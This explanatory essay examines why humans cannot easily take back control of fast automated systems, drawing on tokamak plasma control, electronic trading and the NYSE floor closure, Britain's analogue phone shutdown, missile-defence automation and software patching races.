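A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to generate power from nuclear fusion. A plasma with a tall cross-section retains heat better than a round one, so physicists stretch it with magnets above and below. But if the plasma drifts slightly upward, the upward pull grows and it accelerates towards the wall.

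Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator and then ran on the real machine without further adjustment. It read magnetic sensors and set the voltages on all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. In one experiment it held a plasma nearly twice as tall as it was wide, in which uncorrected errors would grow at a rate of 1,400 per second, doubling about every half millisecond.

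The 2T limit for that plasma is 1.4 milliseconds, so a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds would be about 140 times too slow. An uncorrected error would double 400 times in 0.2 seconds if it could keep growing, but the plasma would hit the wall long before then. A less stretched plasma in another TCV test had a growth rate of 150 per second, which raises the limit to 13 milliseconds, but a person would still be 15 times too slow. The whole sequence that demonstrated the network's basic abilities lasted about a second.

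Newer work has shortened the calculation between measurement and response. Conventional controllers usually take 1 to 2 milliseconds per step to reconstruct the plasma's shape from the magnetic readings, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). On the most stretched TCV plasma, the reconstruction alone could use up the permitted delay. Engineers avoid the problem by controlling vertical position in a separate, simpler and faster loop. The 2025 work instead used a network that skips the reconstruction to control plasma in DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego.

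Nobody has ever steered a stretched plasma by hand, so automation did not replace human control. If the network failed, physicists could use the older controllers, but no amount of staffing, stocks or time would let people do the job by hand. The F-16 is different because its designers gave up a stable layout that human pilots could manage. A low-inertia grid falls between the two. Machines always did the fastest part, but operators now have less time for work that used to be theirs. Restoring that time would mean adding heavy rotating machines, which some grid operators already do, or accepting less electricity from inverters.

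The distinction has little practical effect for fusion today, because an experiment can end early. It would matter if a city came to rely on fusion power stations. People have never been able to run the fusion process, so the city's fallback would have to be another source of electricity.

### Control by setting targets

Engineers often answer worries about fast automation by saying that people remain in control because they set the targets. The pilot chooses a heading, the grid operator a range of voltages and the physicist a plasma shape, while the machine handles the details. There is good reason to accept this, because a fast inner loop can give the person a system that is easier to control. An F-16 with working computers responds to its pilot like a stable aircraft, so the pilot can take a second to think about where to go next. Degrave and colleagues could ask for a snowflake-shaped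 plasma and get it, which they could not have done with manual control.

But targets leave out a great deal. Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible, to give the learning algorithm the most freedom to find a solution. In one experiment they specified the positions and currents of two separate plasmas in the same vessel, and the network determined their shapes. This is harmless if the designer does not care about the shapes. A designer who does care but forgot to specify them can do so before the next experiment, whereas a pilot or a grid operator may not get another chance to correct such an omission.

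The Iberian blackout is a more serious test, because people had set the targets there too. They had chosen the permitted voltages, the fixed proportion in which solar plants absorbed reactive power, and the thresholds at which plants disconnected, some of which were lower than the rules allowed. They could revise these choices over months, but not in the 22 seconds between 12:32:57 and 12:33:19, when the operators could rely only on what they and others had already decided.

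People who set targets for a fast process still depend on its inner control loop. If the X-29's computers stop, the pilot's chosen heading has no effect. Even a safe stop can depend on the controller. An F-16 needs its computers to land. In the TCV tests, the neural network returned the plasma to a simpler shape and reduced its current before shutdown. Switching the network off halfway through would have left the plasma uncontrolled, and in a large reactor, a plasma that hits the wall can damage the vessel. Setting targets therefore lets people direct a fast process, but not take over its control. They can safely switch off the main controller only if another one, such as the X-29's analog system, is ready to bring the process to a stop.

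## Why one participant cannot go back alone

A firm that takes orders or sends out bills usually has more time to react than a pilot or a grid operator, and it may still have the clerks, forms and telephones to work without computers. But it needs counterparties, the organisations whose systems must work with its own for the process to run. If they have closed their order desks, the firm has nobody to deal with by hand, even if it can still do its own part of the work.

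This tends to happen in small, sensible steps. A wholesaler starts taking electronic orders and offers a discount for them. Once most customers have switched, it moves its order clerks to other jobs, and its warehouse software begins to reject any order without a product code. Its suppliers now hear from it within seconds, so they promise faster delivery and hold less stock. Because each firm adapts to the others' machines, a firm that wants to go back cannot undo much of the co-adaptation, which took place inside other companies.

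### Who goes first

Suppose every firm in an industry deals with many others, and a share s of each firm's partners use paper while the rest deal electronically. A firm on paper can deal only with partners on paper and earns 10s. An electronic firm can deal only with electronic partners and earns 10(1 − s) + 2, where the extra 2 is what it saves on clerks and postage. Paper is more profitable when 10s is greater than 12 − 10s, or when s exceeds 0.6.

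If no other firm uses paper, the first firm to return to it earns nothing instead of 12. If three in ten of its partners have already returned, paper earns 3 and electronic dealing earns 9, so the firms that returned give up on paper. If seven in ten have returned, paper earns 7 and electronic dealing earns 5, so the remaining firms return too.

With these payoffs, no firm should want to return, because an all-electronic industry earns 12 a firm and an all-paper one earns 10. But suppose electronic dealing carries a risk that firms ignored at first, such as a one in ten chance each year of a collapse that costs every electronic firm 40. That risk lowers the electronic payoff by an average of 4 a year. An all-electronic industry now earns 8 a firm and would be better off on paper, and the threshold falls to 0.4. But the first firm to go back still drops from 8 to nothing, so every firm can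 want the industry to return to paper without any firm being willing to go first.

Firms could keep a paper desk alongside the electronic system. If the desk costs 1 a year, a firm with both can reach every partner and earns 11. Without the desk it earns 12 − 10s, where s is the share of its partners using paper. The desk therefore pays for itself only while that share is above a tenth, and firms close their desks once it falls below that. A desk kept for emergencies mostly helps the partner whose system has failed, not the firm that pays for it. If that partner brings in 1% of the firm's business, the firm loses at most 0.1 by turning it away, which is less than the desk costs.

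If the electronic network fails for everyone, no firm loses anything by trying paper, and the main problem is a lack of manual capacity. Moving first is hardest when only one firm's system has failed, or only one firm has stopped trusting its system, because its partners still earn 12 from the electronic network.

A regulator can get past the threshold by moving every firm on the same day. It could also pay the first firms to move. The payment would have to exceed 12 a firm at the start, but could stop once 60% had moved. Requiring every firm to keep a paper desk would cost each one 1 a year, and a firm that lost its system would then earn 10 instead of nothing. A dominant firm can also get the others past the threshold without a regulator. If it accounts for 70% of everyone else's business, its announcement puts the others at s = 0.7 and they follow. Large retailers and carmakers moved their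 suppliers to electronic ordering in roughly this way.

Firms often do most of their business with a handful of partners, so a small group that trades mainly within itself could go back to human-run processes together without persuading the rest of the industry. This would not work in stock trading, because traders want access to everyone who might take the other side of a trade.

### The floor auction

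For most of the twentieth century, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traded at one spot on its floor, called a post. A customer phoned a broker, and the broker's firm passed the order to a colleague on the floor, who took it to the post. A dealer there, called the specialist, kept a book of waiting orders and announced the highest price anyone would pay and the lowest anyone would accept.

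Suppose the quoted bid was $40, the offer was $40.25, and the broker had 5,000 shares to buy. The broker could pay $40.25 at once, or call out a bid of $40.125 (prices moved in eighths of a dollar). If another broker in the crowd had shares to sell and shouted "sold", the two wrote down each other's names, and each customer did 12.5 cents a share better, or $625 in total. If nobody answered, the exchange expected the specialist to trade when the price would otherwise have jumped.

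Floor trading needs many traders in one place, but most trading has moved elsewhere. In 2005 the NYSE handled nearly 80% of the trading in the stocks it listed, but by late 2009 only about a quarter. Electronic markets were faster and cheaper, and federal rules had come to favour automated prices. By 2016, US share trading had spread over eleven exchanges, more than 40 alternative trading systems and over 200 broker-dealers that filled customers' orders themselves, according to *Crossed and Locked Quotes in a Multi-Market Simulation*. A pension fund's computer may now split a large order into hundreds of pieces and send them to several of these venues over a few hours.

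The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) reports that the number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred by early 2020. *NYSE Goes All Electronic*, a note from SIFMA, the trade association for American securities firms, estimated that people on a floor were involved in only 1% to 2% of US share trading. That would make s 0.01 or 0.02 in the paper example. A fund that insisted on trading by voice would need sellers who also sent a person to the floor, and hardly any do.

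### Two months without the floor

On 23 March 2020, after two people at the exchange tested positive for Covid-19, the NYSE closed its trading floor but kept its market open. Cunningham (2020), the exchange's president, wrote in *A Necessary Step* that this had never happened in its 228 years. The floor partly reopened on 26 May. Nasdaq, the rival exchange, had no stock-trading floor, so researchers could compare how stocks on the two markets fared.

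NYSE's own study covered all US companies worth more than $500 million. It reported that NYSE stocks had steadier prices and narrower spreads than Nasdaq stocks both before and after the floor closed. (The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, a cost to anyone who trades.) The Congressional Research Service noted that NYSE's data also showed the average spread widening and the amount on offer in the last half hour shrinking once the floor closed.

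This is weak evidence about the floor, though. The "before" period, from 20 February to 20 March, included a historic crash, and the "after" period, to 15 April, was a rebound. Comparing the two exchanges' averages also mixes the effect of the floor with differences between the companies they list. Both exchanges had a commercial interest in the comparison. Mackintosh (2020), Nasdaq's chief economist, disputed the NYSE's claims in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, and the NYSE accused Nasdaq of cherry-picking because five companies made up over 40% of the Nasdaq side of its comparison.

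Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied the closing auction, which matches buyers and sellers at a single price at 4 p.m. Funds use that price to value their holdings. Ordinary traders had to send orders to the NYSE by 3:50. Floor brokers could add, change or withdraw theirs until 3:59:50, and the exchange left those orders out of its published forecast of the auction until 3:55. Hu and Murphy compared this forecast with Nasdaq's before, during and after the closure.

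With the floor closed, the NYSE had matched 84% of the auction's final volume by 3:55, up from 56%. The forecast price also came closer to the final price, by more than a percentage point relative to Nasdaq. When the floor reopened, matched volume fell back to 55% and most of the improvement in the price forecast disappeared. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the early total will be closer to the final one when nobody can send late orders.

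The result for the closing price itself is less clear. During the closure, the gap between NYSE closing prices and the market price just before the auction grew by about 0.04 percentage points relative to Nasdaq, and only about half of that increase disappeared after 26 May. Hu and Murphy doubted that the floor was responsible. If the auction had got the price wrong, one would expect the extra price moves to reverse more strongly by the next morning, and they did not. The later version of *Vestigial Tails?* in *Management Science* argues more firmly that late floor orders make closing prices less efficient, and cites the closure as support.

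*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It matched NYSE stocks with similar Nasdaq ones and measured how the difference between them changed. Without the floor, spreads on the NYSE stocks widened. Their pricing errors, which are temporary departures from what a stock is worth, grew by 2% to 6%, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). An earlier draft quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions.

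To find out why, Brogaard and colleagues compared the stages in which the floor reopened. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), while the market makers, who had replaced the specialists, kept working remotely. Some market makers returned on 17 June but could not accept spoken bids, as Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020) reported. From the differences, they concluded that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

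The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hu and Murphy mostly measured how well traders could foresee the auction, while Brogaard and colleagues measured trading costs and pricing errors. The half-reversal that made Hu and Murphy doubt the floor's role would also be expected if only a quarter of the brokers had come back. However, matched volume returned to its old level with the same few brokers. Both studies also use Nasdaq stocks as a comparison, though many NYSE companies faced supply disruptions at the time that Nasdaq's technology companies largely escaped. On balance, people on the floor probably made trading a little cheaper during the day, while their privileges made the closing auction harder for everyone else to predict.

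Options, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a fixed price, depended more on people. The trading floors' share of US options volume fell from 10.5% to zero in March 2020, according to FIA's *US options markets resilient despite dislocations, NYSE analysis shows*, and electronic auctions absorbed part of that volume. McCrank (2020), in *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, reported that the options exchange Cboe admitted customers could not complete some of their riskiest and most complex orders. Trading at the futures exchange CME was little affected, and in 2021 CME permanently closed most of its pits.

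### The test nobody has run

In March 2020 the NYSE closed its trading floor and continued trading electronically. Its market makers connected from elsewhere, many of its brokers used ordinary electronic orders, and the exchange had regularly rehearsed trading this way. Every other participant already traded electronically, so nobody had to find new counterparties. The closure is therefore good evidence about whether electronic trading can continue without the floor, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people on the floor could trade without machines.

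If 80 brokers were a quarter of the total, the exchange had about 320. By a rough calculation, if each could complete a trade every minute of the six-and-a-half-hour trading day, with two brokers to a trade, they would make 62,400 trades a day. At $10,000 a trade, that comes to $624 million, or 0.7% of the $87.3 billion of NYSE-listed stock traded on a fairly ordinary day in July 2015. Brokers could favour the largest orders, as Asahi's clerks did, but the funds placing those orders would first need staff who could decide on them and phone them in.

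On 8 July 2015, a technical fault led the NYSE to suspend all trading from 11:32 to 15:10. The floor was open and staffed, but the people there did not take over the trading. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016), an analysis by the US markets regulator, shows that it moved to other exchanges, with Nasdaq taking a large part. Total volume in NYSE-listed stocks that day was normal for the year.

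Trading became somewhat more expensive. Within about twenty minutes, the average spread on NYSE-listed stocks rose from 0.183% to 0.269% of the price, while Nasdaq's barely changed. Small companies' shares were affected most, probably because the NYSE was more often the only exchange with the best price for them. The NYSE also resumed trading fifty minutes before its closing auction, which other venues could not easily have replaced because its stocks trade only there at that moment.

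The outage also shows how much control over the pace of trading the exchange has lost. In 1968 it could close on Wednesdays and give every broker's clerks a day to catch up. When it closed for an afternoon in 2015, its customers' computers sent their orders elsewhere. A return to slower trading would now need a decision that bound all the exchanges and off-exchange venues, which only a regulator or Congress could make.

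### Britain's analogue telephone network

Sometimes going back depends on a shared network that its owner is withdrawing. When ransomware hit Asahi, its staff took orders by telephone and fax, and the Kansas courts accepted faxes during their own outage. In Britain, calls and faxes have long run over the analogue Public Switched Telephone Network, which is due to close on 31 January 2027.

The telephone industry announced the closure in November 2017, according to the government's guidance *Moving landlines to digital technologies*. It had good reasons, including a shortage of spare parts. It first aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but then delayed, largely because many elderly and disabled people have alarms that call for help over the old lines.

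*Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026) reported that fewer than 1.5 million lines were left on 24 September. Openreach, the BT subsidiary that runs most of the country's lines, said around one million were left at the end of October, including 300,000 business lines, according to Telecompaper's *Openreach warns one million copper lines still need to migrate to fibre*. So at most half a million lines moved in 36 days. At that pace, the rest would take at least another 72 days, finishing at best about three weeks before the January 2027 deadline. But Openreach expects the remaining lines to be the most complicated.

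Some may be lines their owners have forgotten, such as the emergency telephone in a lift. *UK transition from analogue to digital landlines*, the government's guidance for local authorities, mentions more than 300 known uses of the network, including medical devices. In early December, the telecoms minister wrote to the heads of BT, Virgin Media and KCOM asking for assurances that they would finish the work safely, according to Telecompaper's *UK telecoms minister calls on operators to ensure safe PSTN shutdown*.

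A firm cannot keep its analogue line by paying more, because the line is useless without the exchange equipment at the other end. Digital calls over broadband work well for everyday use, but they are a weaker fallback. The old network sent power down the copper wire, so a plain corded telephone kept working in a power cut. A digital telephone needs a working broadband connection and either mains electricity or a battery. A brewery whose broadband fails may lose its ordering system, email and desk telephones together, and have only mobiles left.

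Here a few dominant companies set a date and moved everyone past the threshold together, as the paper example says they can. It took them more than nine years, with government support and a better product to offer. Going back would need the same coordination and factories to make equipment that suppliers no longer produce.

### Gateways and their limits

People can still work manually when someone converts between their process and the electronic one. Hillingdon Council's *Digital switchover* tells residents they may only need to plug their existing telephone into the broadband router. An investor without a computer can telephone a broker, who types in the order. Cook County's clerks did the same for lawyers who filed on paper. In the paper example, a gateway that charges 1 lets a firm on paper reach every partner and earn 9, 3 less than an electronic firm earns but far better than nothing.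 So one firm can go back alone if the others stay electronic and someone converts between paper and electronic documents.

How well this works depends on how many firms do it. Suppose an industry has 10,000 firms that each send 200 orders a day, and a clerk at the gateway can type in 200 a day. If ten firms use paper, the gateway needs ten clerks. If half of them do, it needs 5,000, and the throughput cliff has moved from the firms to the gateway. A gateway can also have too few users. If it costs £1 million a year to run, 10,000 users pay £100 each, but if only 100 remain, each has to pay £10,000 or the owner shuts it.

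Openreach is providing something similar, called Emergency Voice Access, for people who miss the January deadline. It keeps a basic telephone service running and, where possible, the broadband on the same line. Openreach charges telephone companies £35 a month for the cheaper version, before tax and their own mark-up, and describes the service as temporary. According to Business Quarter's *Openreach warns over remaining legacy connections* (2026), about 44,000 business services that the emergency service does not support were still at risk of disconnection in late November.

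A software gateway avoids the shortage of clerks because adapters can serve millions of old telephones at little cost, but its users still depend on the electronic system behind it. New York's floor brokers now depend on the exchange's computers in the same way. A client can phone a broker and explain an order, but the broker enters it into those computers. When the computers stopped in July 2015, the brokers had to wait until they were running again.

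## Rivals and attackers who set the pace

Partners might agree to return to paper together because all of them could gain, but a rival gains when the other side slows down. Because the opponent determines how much time there is, a side that goes back to human labour can lose even if its process would run well by hand.

An opponent can keep shortening the time available to respond by buying faster equipment, whereas an aircraft's instability is fixed by its design. An opponent who learns that automatic defences are off can also choose that moment to attack, whereas a power station is no more likely to fail on a day when the grid's automatic defences are off. A manual fallback that passes its yearly rehearsal may therefore fail in a real attack, unless someone plays the opponent in the rehearsal.

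### Picking off a stale quote

Market makers offer to buy and sell at any time and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose one offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks American companies at £10.01 each. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching knows the fund is now worth £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other fast firms send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer makes 4p a share, or £40, at the market maker's expense. Traders call this picking off a stale quote, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

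If a market maker is one of ten equally fast firms and its offer becomes too low, the other nine try to buy while it tries to cancel, so it loses nine times in ten. A person cancelling by hand would lose every time. Speed therefore protects a firm's own quotes less than one might expect, and much of the reward for speed comes from trading against other firms' outdated quotes.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines one such opportunity, between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500 index of American shares. As firms spent more to be first, the opportunity's typical duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. The paper estimates that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

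Ordinary market data cannot show how common such races are, because an order that arrives too late leaves no trace in it. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used the failure notices that the London Stock Exchange sends to the losers. Their data, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had obtained using its legal powers, contained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages about 350 large companies' shares over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same shares at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reply to the first. This usually meant within about 180 microseconds (millionths of a second), the time the exchange took to announce a trade plus the fastest response anyone managed.

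The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the UK's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the first loser by 46 microseconds, and the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A person who needs 0.2 seconds to press a button takes more than 4,000 times as long as the typical winning margin. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the money traded. Six firms won 82% of the races.

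An average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that races cost investors around £50 on every £1 million traded, and that removing them would reduce the cost of immediate trades by 17%. They estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in races across the world's stock markets. That figure is rough because they extrapolated from nine weeks in London, and their estimates ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. They also accept that trading has become cheaper since computers replaced people on trading floors, so bringing back human market makers would probably cost investors more than the races do.

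Slower firms can survive in this market. Participants outside the top six provided 58% of the shares that racers took, presumably because the spread they earned on other trades covered their losses. But these firms also traded by computer. A human market maker's quotes would go out of date even after small price changes that any computer can follow, so the human would need a much wider spread, which few customers would choose to pay.

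### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at one price. If the market maker is 100 microseconds slower than its fastest rival, the delay matters only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. If several rivals bid for the stale offer in the same auction, they have to outbid each other. With 1,000 shares on offer at £10.01 and two rivals each willing to pay up to £10.05 for all of them, the price rises to about £10.05, and the market maker loses nothing.

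The short interval between batch auctions would not help a person who takes two seconds to change a quote. The auctions would have to be forty seconds apart for that delay to matter no more than one time in twenty. Even with the short interval, bidding would protect the person's quote if at least two rivals wanted it. Batch auctions therefore reduce the penalty for being slow, although nobody proposed them as a way to bring people back.

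Taiwan's stock exchange used five-second auctions until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest stocks with stocks in South Korea, where the response to the pandemic was similar. After the switch, market makers lost more to well-timed orders. Trading became more expensive, except in the less active stocks, where market makers' other costs and profits fell enough to offset the losses. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by contrast, reported narrower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer.

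Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in continuous trading. The switch to continuous trading came in the middle of the Covid crash, so the choice of comparison matters a lot. Indriawan and colleagues used a pre-pandemic baseline as well as the Korean stocks, which makes their result more convincing. But they had to estimate the spread during the auction period from unfilled orders, so some of the difference could come from the measurement.

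*Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) studied Base, a blockchain on which people trade digital assets, after it began processing batches of transactions ten times as often. Arbitrageurs earned more and liquidity worsened, although one might have expected faster price updates to help.

Major stock exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions by 2024, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). One likely reason is that exchanges earn fees on volume, and volume in Taiwan rose when the auctions ended. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes periodic auctions on some European exchanges, but these run alongside continuous trading, so racers can stay in the continuous market.

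A speed bump, which delays orders on purpose, is a smaller change. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds, longer than nine in ten of the London races lasted, and uses the time to update the prices of some resting orders. The SEC had to reinterpret its rules to allow the delay, and its staff advised that delays under a millisecond were too small to matter. When IEX became a full exchange, it added stocks in alphabetical groups, which created a natural experiment. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average as each group joined.

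A different design, used by the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha from 2015, did less well. It imposed a random delay of one to three milliseconds on orders for immediate execution, but not on market makers' cancellations. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast market makers used the delay to watch other exchanges and cancel their quotes before the delayed orders arrived. Those market makers made more money, while other market makers and the market as a whole did worse. But *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a paper listed in the Bank of Canada's *G1* (2018) research catalogue, found no effect on trading costs across the market. TSX Alpha later replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond, according to TSX (2023).

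In New York, a speed bump at the Amex exchange reduced two measures of high-frequency trading by 2.8% and 4.6%, according to *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026), which also cites evidence that spreads widened afterwards. The details of a speed bump matter more than the length of the delay, and a speed bump that only some participants can use mostly moves profits between participants. None of these exchanges slowed trading enough for people to take part.

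### Warning times for missiles

Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying just above the sea. The distance at which a ship can first detect it, in kilometres, is about 4.1 × (√a + √b), where a is the height of the radar and b the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that distance is about 28 kilometres. The missile then arrives in 93 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, and in 28 seconds if it flies at 1,000 metres a second.

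The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose the ship's interceptors also fly at 1,000 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. Against the fast missile, the crew must launch within 24 seconds of detection. If they want time to fire again after a miss, and need 5 seconds to see whether the first shot worked, they must launch the first interceptor within 10 seconds. If the radar takes 5 of those seconds to confirm that the target is real, a person has 5 seconds to decide. Against the slower missile, the same calculation leaves about 70 seconds.

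Several navies therefore use automatic modes. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun found on many warships, can search for, track and fire at targets without further orders. The Aegis system, which controls a warship's longer-range missiles, can engage by itself when a target meets conditions that officers set in advance, such as speed, height and direction. The crew still decides when to turn the mode on, what counts as a threat and whether to stop an engagement. In a fast attack, the decision whether to stop may be a formality, because a person with 5 seconds has hardly any information the system lacks.

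Leaving an automated defense off can be fatal. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's automated Phalanx gun was on standby. But the crew had known about the aircraft long before it fired, so they had time to prepare.

Leaving an automatic defence on can also be fatal. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to respond, fired and killed both airmen. Another battery shot down an American jet less than two weeks later. A US Defense Science Board review found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust it. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 flights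 by friendly aircraft. Mistaking even one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The board recommended giving the operators more control.

### The talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to develop rules within two years for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Most states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, which disappointed human rights groups. Governments have not yet settled whether the rules will be binding.

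A rule that required a person to approve every shot would be hard to apply on a ship whose crew has 5 seconds to decide. Negotiators could instead limit what an automatic weapon may attack, where and for how long, as the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed. A gun that fires only at fast missiles close to its own ship would probably fit such limits. A drone that spends hours searching a city for people would not, and its operators would usually have more time to decide. The case for automating missile defence therefore does not apply to every weapon called defensive.

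Even a good rule on automation would not change missile flight times, but a treaty that restricts the missiles themselves can give both sides more time to decide. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, under a treaty that lasted until 2019. The banned missiles included American ones in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory in about ten minutes, compared with about half an hour for missiles launched from the United States.

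### Patches and the PHP emergency

In computer security, defenders need to install the fix for a flaw before attackers exploit it. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reported that the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack that exploits the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Defenders did not keep pace. Verizon's annual study of data breaches reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

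In October 2026, attackers tried to exploit two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, before fixes were available. The PHP team had scheduled the fixes for the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, for 14:00 UTC on 21 October (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Amazon's decoy servers, which it runs to attract attackers, recorded an attempt on 17 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several other security companies had also seen attempts before the release.

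During those four days, faster patching could not have helped because no update was available yet. A PHP developer said publicly that updating was the only real protection, so owners who knew about the flaws could either accept the risk or take their sites offline, and some did go offline. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that after the release, companies including Cisco, Fortinet and Red Hat checked their own products and governments urged immediate patching. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. These can take longer to fix because the owner may have to change other software first.

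Arghire also reported that mass activity began shortly after the release. That does not necessarily mean mass break-ins, because attackers can probe many servers without getting into them.

Suppose a company has 1,000 exposed servers and an engineer needs half an hour to update and check each one. Twenty engineers would take 25 hours. If attackers reach each unpatched server at a random time, after two days on average, they would get to about 220 servers before the engineers did. A tool that updates ten servers, checks that they still work and then updates the rest, all within an hour, would cut that to about 20. If the company instead took every server offline until engineers had updated it, attackers would reach none, but customers would wait 12 or 13 hours on average. That wait may be acceptable for a newspaper but not for a hospital.

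Automatic updating brings its own danger. Customers of the security company CrowdStrike had accepted rapid updates because attackers move fast. In July 2024 the company sent a faulty update to their Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million of them, and technicians had to repair many by hand, one at a time.

### Acting alone and acting by agreement

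Defenders can gain some time without anyone's consent. A fleet can put a radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up, which extends the horizon for the same low missile to about 235 kilometres. If the radar is powerful enough to detect the missile at that range, the fleet has almost four minutes before a missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second arrives. A company can connect fewer machines to the internet, so that fewer need urgent updates. Like stock in a factory, these buffers cost money every day, whether or not an attack comes.

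Slowing the contest itself takes an agreement, which is harder to keep among rivals than among partners. Suppose two rivals earn 10 each if both work at human speed and 8 each if both automate, since the machines cost money and neither side gains an advantage. If only one automates, it earns 13 and the other earns 3. Each therefore earns more by automating, whether or not the other does. Partners who have all gone back to paper have no reason to switch back alone, but rivals are still tempted to automate even after both have slowed down.

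An agreement can still last if cheating is detected quickly. A rival that automates in secret gains 3 a year, then loses 2 a year compared with the agreement once the other side follows. If it is caught after one year, it is worse off by the end of the third. If it stays hidden for five years, it gains 15, and the other side needs more than seven years of retaliation to cancel that gain.

This makes trading the easiest of the three contests to slow down. Exchanges publish their rules, every member can see when auctions happen, and a regulator can punish a breach. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors could also count missiles and watch them being destroyed. But an inspector who finds a Patriot battery in manual mode learns little, because its crew can switch modes in seconds.

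Criminals who break into computers will not sign agreements, so the agreement that matters is among defenders. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers and keep quiet until a fix is ready. With PHP, a single early leak was enough to make the maintainers' timetable work in the attackers' favor.

### Races that leave time to think

Many people who claim to be in a race have more time than they think. In stock trading, only the firms that quote prices have to react in microseconds. A pension fund that buys £10 million of shares loses about £500 to latency arbitrage whether its manager made the decision in a second or a week. So a person can make the decision even if computers carry out the order.

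Most software flaws also leave time for a person to decide. In the same week as the emergency, researchers revealed another PHP flaw that could let attackers run their own code on a server, but it did not get an emergency patch, according to *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Suppose a faulty update and a break-in would each cost a company £1 million, and one update in 500 is faulty. Waiting a day to test an update then saves £2,000 on average. If the chance of a break-in during that day is one in 10,000, waiting costs £100 on average, so the company should test first. If the chance is one in 100, as it might be during an emergency, waiting costs £10,000 and the company should update at once. The company can let a person decide in ordinary cases and update automatically only in the few that cannot wait.

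Having more time doesn't guarantee a good decision. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had several minutes to identify an approaching aircraft and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and believed they were under attack. A slower procedure might have helped, but so might closer attention to the Aegis data.

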